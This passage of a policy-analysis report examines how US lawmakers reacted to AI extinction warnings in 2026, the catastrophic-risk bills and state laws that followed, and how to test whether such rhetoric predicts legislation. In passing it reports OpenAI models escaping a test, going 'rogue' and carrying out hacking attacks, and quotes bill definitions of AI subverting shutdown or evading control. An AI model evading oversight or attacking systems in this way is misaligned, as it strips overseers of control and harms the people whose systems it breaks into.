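Some Republicans were using similar words before September. In July, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters that a bill he was writing would address "catastrophic risks" from AI, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026). He had been working on it "for quite a while", so his interest at least partly predated OpenAI's disclosure.

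On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to do so. The announcement came five days before Coxon's post, so the post cannot have caused it. But it was hardly independent of events. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, the two men cited the July disclosure at length, and Sanders said there was a frightening new story "nearly every day". His February speech is therefore better evidence that he would have spoken anyway. Also on 3 September, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that a Democrat and a Republican in the House had introduced a milder bill on "rogue AI".

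After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views by 9 September. A day later it had 142 million.

Almost none of this was new. Hinton had already estimated the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that Amodei and many others had given similar warnings for years. September is therefore a useful test of what prompts members to speak. The experts' stated view had changed much less than the size of their audience, so members who spoke up only then were probably responding to the attention, or to a feeling that the summer's incidents had made old warnings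 more believable.

### Who spoke, and what they said

Rozen, reporting for Reuters on 10 September, called the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff, because it included lawmakers who seldom argued forcefully in debates on AI. She found that Democrats led the calls for rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. Solender counted "dozens" of members in all.

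The table lists twelve officials whose words or requests reporters recorded, including Sanders and Casar, who spoke before Coxon. "Not established" in the last column means that only a full search of the official's past statements would settle the matter.

| Date, 2026 | Official | Party | Words or request | Catastrophic-risk language? | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Sept | Bernie Sanders | Independent | Ban AI that can operate "beyond our control" | Yes | Warned in December 2025 and February 2026 |
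| 3 Sept | Greg Casar | Democrat | Today's models "cannot be properly controlled" | Yes | Led the August letter |
| 9 Sept | Anna Paulina Luna | Republican | A "special session on AI" | No | Not established |
| By 10 Sept | Ted Cruz | Republican | "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" | Yes | Not established |
| By 10 Sept | Mark Kelly | Democrat | Washington "needs to wake up" | No | Not established |
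| By 10 Sept | Ro Khanna | Democrat | A plan for the "potential harms of AI" | No | Raised outside safety checks in June 2025; signed the August letter |
| By 10 Sept | Lori Trahan | Democrat | "The call is coming from inside the House" | No | Not established |
| By 11 Sept | Nathaniel Moran | Republican | "we need AI to flourish", with prudent rules | No | Asked about automated AI research in June 2025 |
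| By 11 Sept | Johnny Olszewski | Democrat | "act with urgency" | No | Not established |
| 10 and 14 Sept | Donald Trump | Republican | AI "destroying Humanity" is a "HOAX" | Denies the risk | Not established |
| By 15 Sept | Richard Blumenthal | Democrat | AI agents can "wreak havoc" on computer systems | Borderline | Spoke of extinction in July 2023 |
| By 15 Sept | Josh Hawley | Republican | Same letter as Blumenthal | Borderline | Stressed other harms in July 2023 |

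Of the ten officials who enter the table after Coxon's post, Cruz is the only one whose quoted words clearly assert a catastrophic risk. On television he spoke only of "catastrophic risks". The post on X quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) makes clear that he meant biological and nuclear threats, rather than machines escaping human control, the fear Coxon had made famous.

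The event therefore increased the number of officials calling for action on AI far more than the number saying, in their own words, that AI could kill everyone. This conclusion depends on how much context a coder reads. Kelly wanted Washington to "take this seriously" in a week when "this" could easily include extinction. Trahan borrowed a horror-film line about a killer already in the house, then mentioned that safety researchers were resigning. A generous coder who read each reply alongside Coxon's post might accept most of them as warnings of extinction, while a strict coder who read only the quoted words would accept Cruz's.

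Reporters also shorten politicians' statements, so some may have been stronger in full. In the same round of reactions as Trahan, Sanders said that AI's own builders admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", according to The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade*. He attributed the warning to others, as he had in February.

Statements by officials who had already spoken about AI are easier to interpret. Sanders used much the same language before and after the event. Blumenthal had spoken of extinction three years earlier. Khanna and Moran had shown an interest in advanced AI at the 2025 hearing, and in September they proposed policies without repeating the extinction warning. Hawley's vocabulary changed most. In 2023 he was worried about corporations controlling AI, and in 2026 he and Blumenthal wrote about "rogue AI agent swarms". Two data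 points are too few to establish whether or when he changed his mind.

Some officials disagreed with the warnings. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Trump, asked about them on 10 September, had no such concerns. He did express concern about losing to China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). Four days later, in a post quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Speaker Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

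The same event could therefore lead more officials to assert the danger and more to deny it. Others disagreed without saying so publicly. One senior House Democrat, who spoke to Solender on condition of anonymity, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Public statements probably made Democrats look more united than they were.

### Other explanations for September

Reporters chose most of the names in the table, and they tend to choose people who answer quickly or say something quotable. They also repeat one another's material. Luna's call for a special session and Kelly's remark were each a single post, but both appeared in several stories that week. Rozen's description of the reaction as "broader" is a knowledgeable reporter's judgement, not a count.

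News stories can also group different fears together. The Independent wrote in December 2025 that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had "echoed Sanders' fears", but the remark it quoted was about an AI investment bubble causing a crisis like the one in 2008.

Too much else happened in September to conclude that Coxon and Hubinger prompted every statement. On 3 September OpenAI released a new model. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, and California's governor signed a law on auditing AI products. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) lists more events. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had stopped several attempts by scientists to do research that could have produced biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported another attack by OpenAI's agents, and Amodei published an essay calling on the industry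 to slow down.

Wimbish and Dayen saw all this as evidence of a panic, and they thought a panic was a terrible time to make policy. For measurement, only the first two or three days after Coxon's post offer a reasonably clean test, because statements from the following week could be responses to any of half a dozen stories. Even those first days overlap with OpenAI's announcement. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter cited the summer's hacking incidents, and each had already written to OpenAI about them, so they might well have sent it even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

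The concern also spread outside government. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined the same event in Washington on 15 September. Bannon held no office, so a count of officials should exclude him, though a study of how the warning spread should include him.

The midterm elections were eight weeks away. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, including $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the large AI companies. Candidates had good reason to talk about AI. Democrats, then in the minority, could also blame Republicans for doing nothing, as Joe Morelle of New York did when Solender interviewed him. The party gap in September may therefore have come partly from Democrats being in opposition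 during a campaign.

### October to December 2026

The House began a six-week recess in mid-September that lasted until after the election on 3 November, so posts on X, interviews and campaign speeches are better sources for those weeks than floor speeches.

AI was still a political issue in November. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could have answered yes without having heard of Coxon. Outside Washington, Andy Burnham and António Guterres both made statements that month on controlling AI or managing its risks. Neither was among the American politicians who had reacted in September, so their statements show that international leaders were still discussing the subject, but not that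 any new speaker kept talking about it.

On 2 December, 85 days after Coxon's post and well past the first wave of coverage, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and said it threatened the "very future existence of the human race", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). But Sanders was the politician most likely to keep raising the issue. On 9 September, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) had already described him as one of the few members of Congress to have sounded the alarm consistently.

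His statement is consistent with the idea of a small core of officials who raise the danger whether or not AI is dominating the news. Neither his statement nor Oz Amram's tracker from November, which does not require members to repeat a warning, can show whether the wider group kept raising it. The better test is whether those with no established record before September, such as Luna, Kelly and Olszewski, do so again. If most of them do in early 2027, with the election over and no new shock to prompt them, the event will have had a lasting effect on what officials say.

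## Does the language predict bills, laws and spending?

In September 2026, when much of Congress was calling for action in response to extinction warnings, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said "we need AI to flourish". A search for catastrophic-risk language would miss that remark, and someone relying on it would wrongly predict that Moran would not act on AI risk. Seven weeks earlier, he and Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government order a company to shut down an AI model. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), published by Lieu's office, Moran said that AI would keep advancing, "and it should", but that people had to stay able to control it. Congress has not passed the bill, so a count of laws alone would also leave out his action.

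### Steps from a speech to enforcement

*Policy action* means a step with formal effect, which excludes speeches. A legislator's first such step is usually to introduce a bill. Colleagues can then cosponsor it, a committee can approve it, both chambers can pass it and the president can sign it. Congress must then fund the law, and an agency must enforce it. One member can introduce a bill alone, but committee chairs and party leaders choose which bills get a vote.

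Few AI bills advance far in Congress. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens in both chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These figures cover all AI bills, so the number that concern catastrophe is smaller at each stage.

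Catastrophic-risk language should predict bill introductions best, partly because someone who writes a bill to ban superintelligence will almost certainly warn people about superintelligence. It should predict enactment much less well, because enactment depends on leaders who may not share the worry.

### What Congress has enacted

Most of the AI provisions that Congress has enacted have little to do with catastrophe. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) examined 147 enactments from January 2020 to March 2025, most of which came from the annual acts that authorise defence programmes. AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University.

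The typical enactment orders a study, supports research or training, or brings agencies and companies together. Enactments that address risks or harms are less common than those offering this kind of support, but not necessarily rare. Very few enactments place concrete requirements on AI systems. The most common risk topic is security, followed by reliability and safety. The safety category covers a review of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, which a study of catastrophic risk might include, but it also covers military systems' ability to operate without GPS.

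The database treats a single section of an act as a separate document, so the 147 enactments come from fewer than 147 acts. One section lets the Pentagon fund lessons for school cadets in thirteen subjects, including AI. Counting each section as a law could make one long defence act look like a surge in lawmaking. More than half of the period also came before ChatGPT's release, so the warnings of 2023 cannot explain the enactments from that part of it.

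Carvão and colleagues built an instrument that could search such collections for particular concerns. They chose 91 policies as models for five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They then wrote 31 definitions of more specific aims, such as human oversight or incident reporting. Software cuts each policy into overlapping pieces of 200 words and turns every piece and every definition into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares them by cosine similarity:

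similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists, *a · b* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. Passages with similar meanings should score close to 1. The policy's score for each aim comes from its best-matching piece, so hundreds of pages on other subjects don't lower it. The weights are a matter of judgement. For example, testing requirements make up 25 per cent of the safety score and whistleblower protection 10 per cent.

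Of the 91 policies, 73 scored highest on the goal each was supposed to represent. Most of the mismatches were among the 20 safety policies, which on average scored slightly higher for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety (53.3). Carvão and colleagues regard this overlap as real, because a law on cybersecurity can serve both goals. They found similar overlaps in 883 American documents from AGORA.

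None of the 31 definitions is about extinction or loss of control, so the published scores don't measure either. A researcher could add a definition, but the scores would still measure only a passage's subject, not its legal effect. A bill requiring every developer to install a kill switch would probably score about the same as a bill forbidding states to require one. To determine legal effect, a person would have to read the high-scoring passages and record who must do what.

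### Bills that carry the language

Four bills use or imply catastrophic-risk language and go well beyond commissioning another study.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provision | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal, US Senate | Compulsory federal testing of the largest models | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran, US House | Federal power to order a shutdown | In committee |
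| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar, US Congress | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI | Announced, September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Sobel, House of Commons | Ban backed by criminal penalties | Introduced, 2026 |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025, has the most explicit wording. It would have the Department of Energy help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity" and propose ways to manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join a testing programme at the department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a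 fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" much more broadly than most people would. Any of seven kinds of behaviour qualifies, including subverting shutdown mechanisms and behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, the second includes a chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French. If the bill passed, official reports could record thousands of loss-of-control scenarios, and a researcher counting the phrase would find what would look like a sharp rise in alarm.

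The bill also shows that Hawley's vocabulary had changed by September 2025, a year before Jacob Coxon's post. In July 2023 he listened to warnings of extinction but talked about workers, children and corporate power. The bill he later sponsored is about loss of control, but it also reflects his earlier concerns, since its list of adverse incidents includes damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets.

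By about May 2026 the bill had only two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who joined that March, according to PRIA, a website that tracks legislation. In September the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, Solender reported. The bill also sets no budget for the testing programme, so Congress would have to fund it separately if the bill became law.

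The Kill Switch Act addresses loss of control more practically. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models, and to report failures to the government. The Department of Homeland Security could then order anything from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The sponsors introduced the bill in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, and Lieu warned at the time that powerful systems could "go rogue". Its backers included ControlAI and the AI Policy Network, which employs Mark Beall, who had warned Congress in 2025 about loss of control.

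It is doubtful that the Sanders-Casar ban should count as a bill, because Axios noted that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had not released the full text when they announced it on 3 September. The proposal would direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Even a proposal this drastic should be counted as a statement if it has been announced without a text. A researcher should find its bill number and date in the congressional record before counting it as introduced.

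ControlAI drafted Britain's bill and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill targets AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Offenders could go to prison, and the government would have a duty to seek a global ban. Out-Law says bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time.

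The wording of Sobel's bill is as much evidence of ControlAI's vocabulary as of his own. His decision to introduce it is better evidence of his views, especially because he belongs to the governing party and ministers do not support a ban. A dataset should therefore record both who drafted and who sponsored each bill.

### The laws that passed

On the day Hawley introduced his bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by "evading the control" of its developer or user. Large developers must publish their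 plans for managing such risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version used the term "critical harm" and set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

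These laws show that catastrophic-risk language can survive to final passage, but in a much milder sense than "extinction". Fifty-one serious injuries would meet SB 53's threshold, whereas *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gave several million deaths as its example of a catastrophe. A lower threshold makes sense in a law because a regulator needs a harm that could actually happen and that it could prove. The lower threshold also means that a senator who says "catastrophic" may mean harm on the scale of a bad industrial accident.

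Both laws passed in 2025, between the public alarms of 2023 and 2026, which counts against the idea that officials act on the danger only while it is in the headlines. They are weaker evidence that speeches lead to laws. SB 53 passed a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, left out of SB 53 the liability and mandatory testing provisions that had helped defeat SB 1047. His concern may explain why he tried again, but these concessions are probably a better explanation of why SB 53 became law.

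In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California laws: SB 813, under which the state will approve independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Neither includes the kill switch that SB 1047 would have required. Newsom signed the auditing law the day after Coxon's post, so the legislature must have written it before then. The state has until 2029 to set up the register, so a study that ended in 2026 could count the law's enactment but could not tell whether anyone would enforce it.

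### Congress since September 2026

By early December, no bill to control frontier AI had become federal law. The most promising attempt came from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse cites people with knowledge of their talks who said that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the bill built on legislation Thune and Klobuchar had already got through committee in the previous Congress, so Coxon may have sped up the senators' work, but the idea came before his resignation.

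Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators' draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the negotiations had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

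Congress already had little time to act before the midterms when Coxon's post appeared. Eight days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action by then as "essentially shut". House Speaker Mike Johnson thought that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies "can self-regulate". Several people at a Republican senators' policy lunch a week after the post said that AI regulation had barely come up. Another obstacle was overriding state laws, which Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed if the federal standard was too weak.

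There was more activity in committees than on the floor. On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing and announced plans to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). In October Cantwell published a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In November members formed a bipartisan caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026). These steps show that interest lasted beyond September, but none of them changed the law, and they should be counted separately from bills.

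Then came three much more ambitious texts, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared on 4 December. All three would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and insist on meaningful human oversight, which in effect would allow them to ban fully automated AI research.
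- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim argues that politicians' vague statements have "turned into concrete bill text". This is the best evidence from 2026 that warnings lead to bills, and the order of events is consistent with that. But the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal and Kill Switch bills all existed before September, so some members had bill text ready before the vague statements. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has not been introduced.

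Stronger wording may also lose votes. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan led the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three by Hashim's account, has one Republican backer.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills as sitting in committee while members looked ahead to the next Congress. Bills that have not passed when that Congress convenes in January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A study that tracked bills by number would record many of them as new bills in early 2027, so it should compare the texts and count each reintroduced bill only once.

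### What other studies found about words and policy

Officials' language can change without their policies changing much. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government had published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Ethics came up in 57 of them and innovation in 59, but ethics was the dominant theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Ethical concerns tended to appear in introductions and mission statements and to be less prominent in the specific measures, which were mostly about research, data, skills and cooperation with industry.

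Schiff suggests that ethical aims became policy more easily when a technical fix seemed available, as with privacy, than when they challenged the goal of innovation. If catastrophic risk works the same way, safety tests and incident reports are more likely to become policy than a ban on superintelligence, however often officials mention extinction. The study is only indirect evidence for this. Schiff was the only coder, the documents predate ChatGPT's release, and warnings by famous figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appear in them.

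Laws can also change the language. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest, 2021) tested this with smoking bans, using more than 52,000 newspaper paragraphs from 49 American states between 1996 and 2013. For each state, the researchers identified the other states whose policies it tended to copy. As more of those other states adopted bans, the state's newspapers wrote more about some practical matters, such as casinos and enforcement, and less about others, such as bars and restaurants. Coverage of the two main moral arguments, freedom and health, did not change in response.

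The study tests only whether laws change moral language, so it leaves open whether moral language helps produce laws. Gilardi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that language matters. When coverage of the American death penalty turned to innocent people on death row, public opinion and the number of death sentences changed too. For AI, their own result is a reason to be careful about inferring cause from timing. Now that California has defined catastrophic risk, legislators in other states may borrow the phrase along with the law. Their use of it would then be a consequence of California's policy, even if it came before their own state's bill.

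Agreement about a danger is also a poor predictor of whether legislators will agree on a remedy. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to address, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans chose major concern. But 67 per cent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they invited took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

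Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI measures through state legislatures. Idaho's bill originally required proof that software used in pretrial decisions was free of bias. After its sponsor dropped that requirement and stressed transparency instead, the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously. In Colorado, a bill about discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. They conclude that both parties can support action on a new and loosely defined problem, but divide once it touches an old dispute or calls for tougher rules.

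Extinction is a new problem for legislators, and neither party is closely identified with it, which may help explain why a conservative such as Hawley could join Blumenthal. But once bills specify licences, fines and a new regulator, legislators return to the old argument about the size of government. All four state measures became law, so the study cannot show whether failed bills followed the same pattern.

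### A fair test

The simplest fair test asks whether legislators who warn of catastrophe in one period are more likely than similar colleagues to cosponsor safety bills in the next. A researcher could code speeches from January to June, skip July, and record cosponsorships from August to December. With *p* as the probability that a legislator cosponsors, the model would be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × warned + b₂ × party + b₃ × committee + b₄ × media exposure + b₅ × past cosponsorships

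If b₁ is clearly above zero, warnings help to predict cosponsorship even after the model accounts for the other factors. The media variable could be coverage of AI in each member's local newspapers, which would differ between members, but not national coverage, which is the same for everybody in any one period. Past cosponsorships matter because some members cosponsor almost any bill.

An invented legislature of 100 members shows why the controls are necessary. Forty members have warned of catastrophe and 60 have not.

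| | Warned: cosponsored | Did not warn: cosponsored |
|---|---|---|
| On the technology committee | 12 of 24 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Not on the committee | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 7 of 56 (12.5%) |
| All members | 14 of 40 (35%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

In the bottom row alone, members who warned were more than twice as likely to cosponsor. The odds ratio is (14/26) / (9/51), or about 3.1, which corresponds to a b₁ of about 1.1. But the two groups cosponsored at the same rate on the committee, and also off it, so b₁ falls to zero once the model includes committee membership. The whole difference arises because 60 per cent of the members who warned sit on the committee, against 7 per cent of the rest. Committee members hear more about AI and have more occasion both to speak about it and to sign bills.

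Controlling for committee membership could also hide a real effect. Some members may have asked for the seat because they feared AI, in which case joining the committee was one way they acted on that fear. Using committee assignments from before 2023 would reduce this problem but leave out newer members.

A single real bill would rarely provide enough data. The Senate Commerce Committee has 28 members, like the committee in the example, but only one of them had cosponsored the Hawley-Blumenthal bill by about June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Under a common rule of thumb, a model needs at least ten cosponsors for every variable. Even the invented legislature, with 23 cosponsors, has enough for only about two variables. The researcher would have to pool many bills from several years, including ones that failed, since members cosponsor far more bills than they pass.

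Members usually announce a bill with a press release full of warnings, and those warnings are part of the action being predicted. Lieu's remark about AI going rogue came with the introduction of his bill, and Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a force so uncontrollable" while presenting his. Counting either remark as earlier rhetoric would guarantee that the language appeared to predict the bill. The skipped month helps, but drafting can take longer than that, so the researcher should also exclude any statement that mentions a bill its speaker later sponsors.

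A further check is to run the same model on bills unrelated to catastrophe, such as ones on deepfakes or farm subsidies. If members who warn about extinction also cosponsor more of these bills, they are probably just more active than their colleagues. Warnings would be informative only if they predicted support for safety bills better than support for other bills.

### Slow effects and action outside Congress

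Even a careful six-month test could miss an influence that takes years. Blumenthal spoke of human extinction at a hearing in July 2023 and helped introduce the risk evaluation bill 26 months later. Following members for three or four years would catch cases like his, but elections, incidents and new products would also have more time to change members' minds. Over a period that long, almost any bill will follow some earlier warning, whether or not the warning influenced it.

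Warnings could also change which provisions are politically acceptable, even if no bill passes. In mid-September, the Senate's draft would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The draft and the bills have different sponsors, so they are not directly comparable, and Cantwell had objected to weak federal standards for her own reasons. But coding individual provisions could reveal an influence that a count of enacted laws would miss.

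The executive branch's policy is harder to predict from speeches. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and opposed new restrictions, but his administration used an export law to keep some of Anthropic's models from the public temporarily because of their hacking abilities. In December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim writes that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the administration is already doing. Hawley said in September that the administration was informally doing some of the testing in his bill, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

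Trump's words would therefore have been a poor guide to what his officials did. The officials may have listened to people who feared a loss of control, or they may have worried mainly about cyberattacks, which people can fear without believing that AI could cause extinction. The instructions to the auditors would help show which. If the auditors have to test whether models resist shutdown or hide their abilities, loss of control was probably among the officials' concerns. If they only have to check whether models can break into computer systems, the summer's hacking incidents are enough to explain what the officials did.
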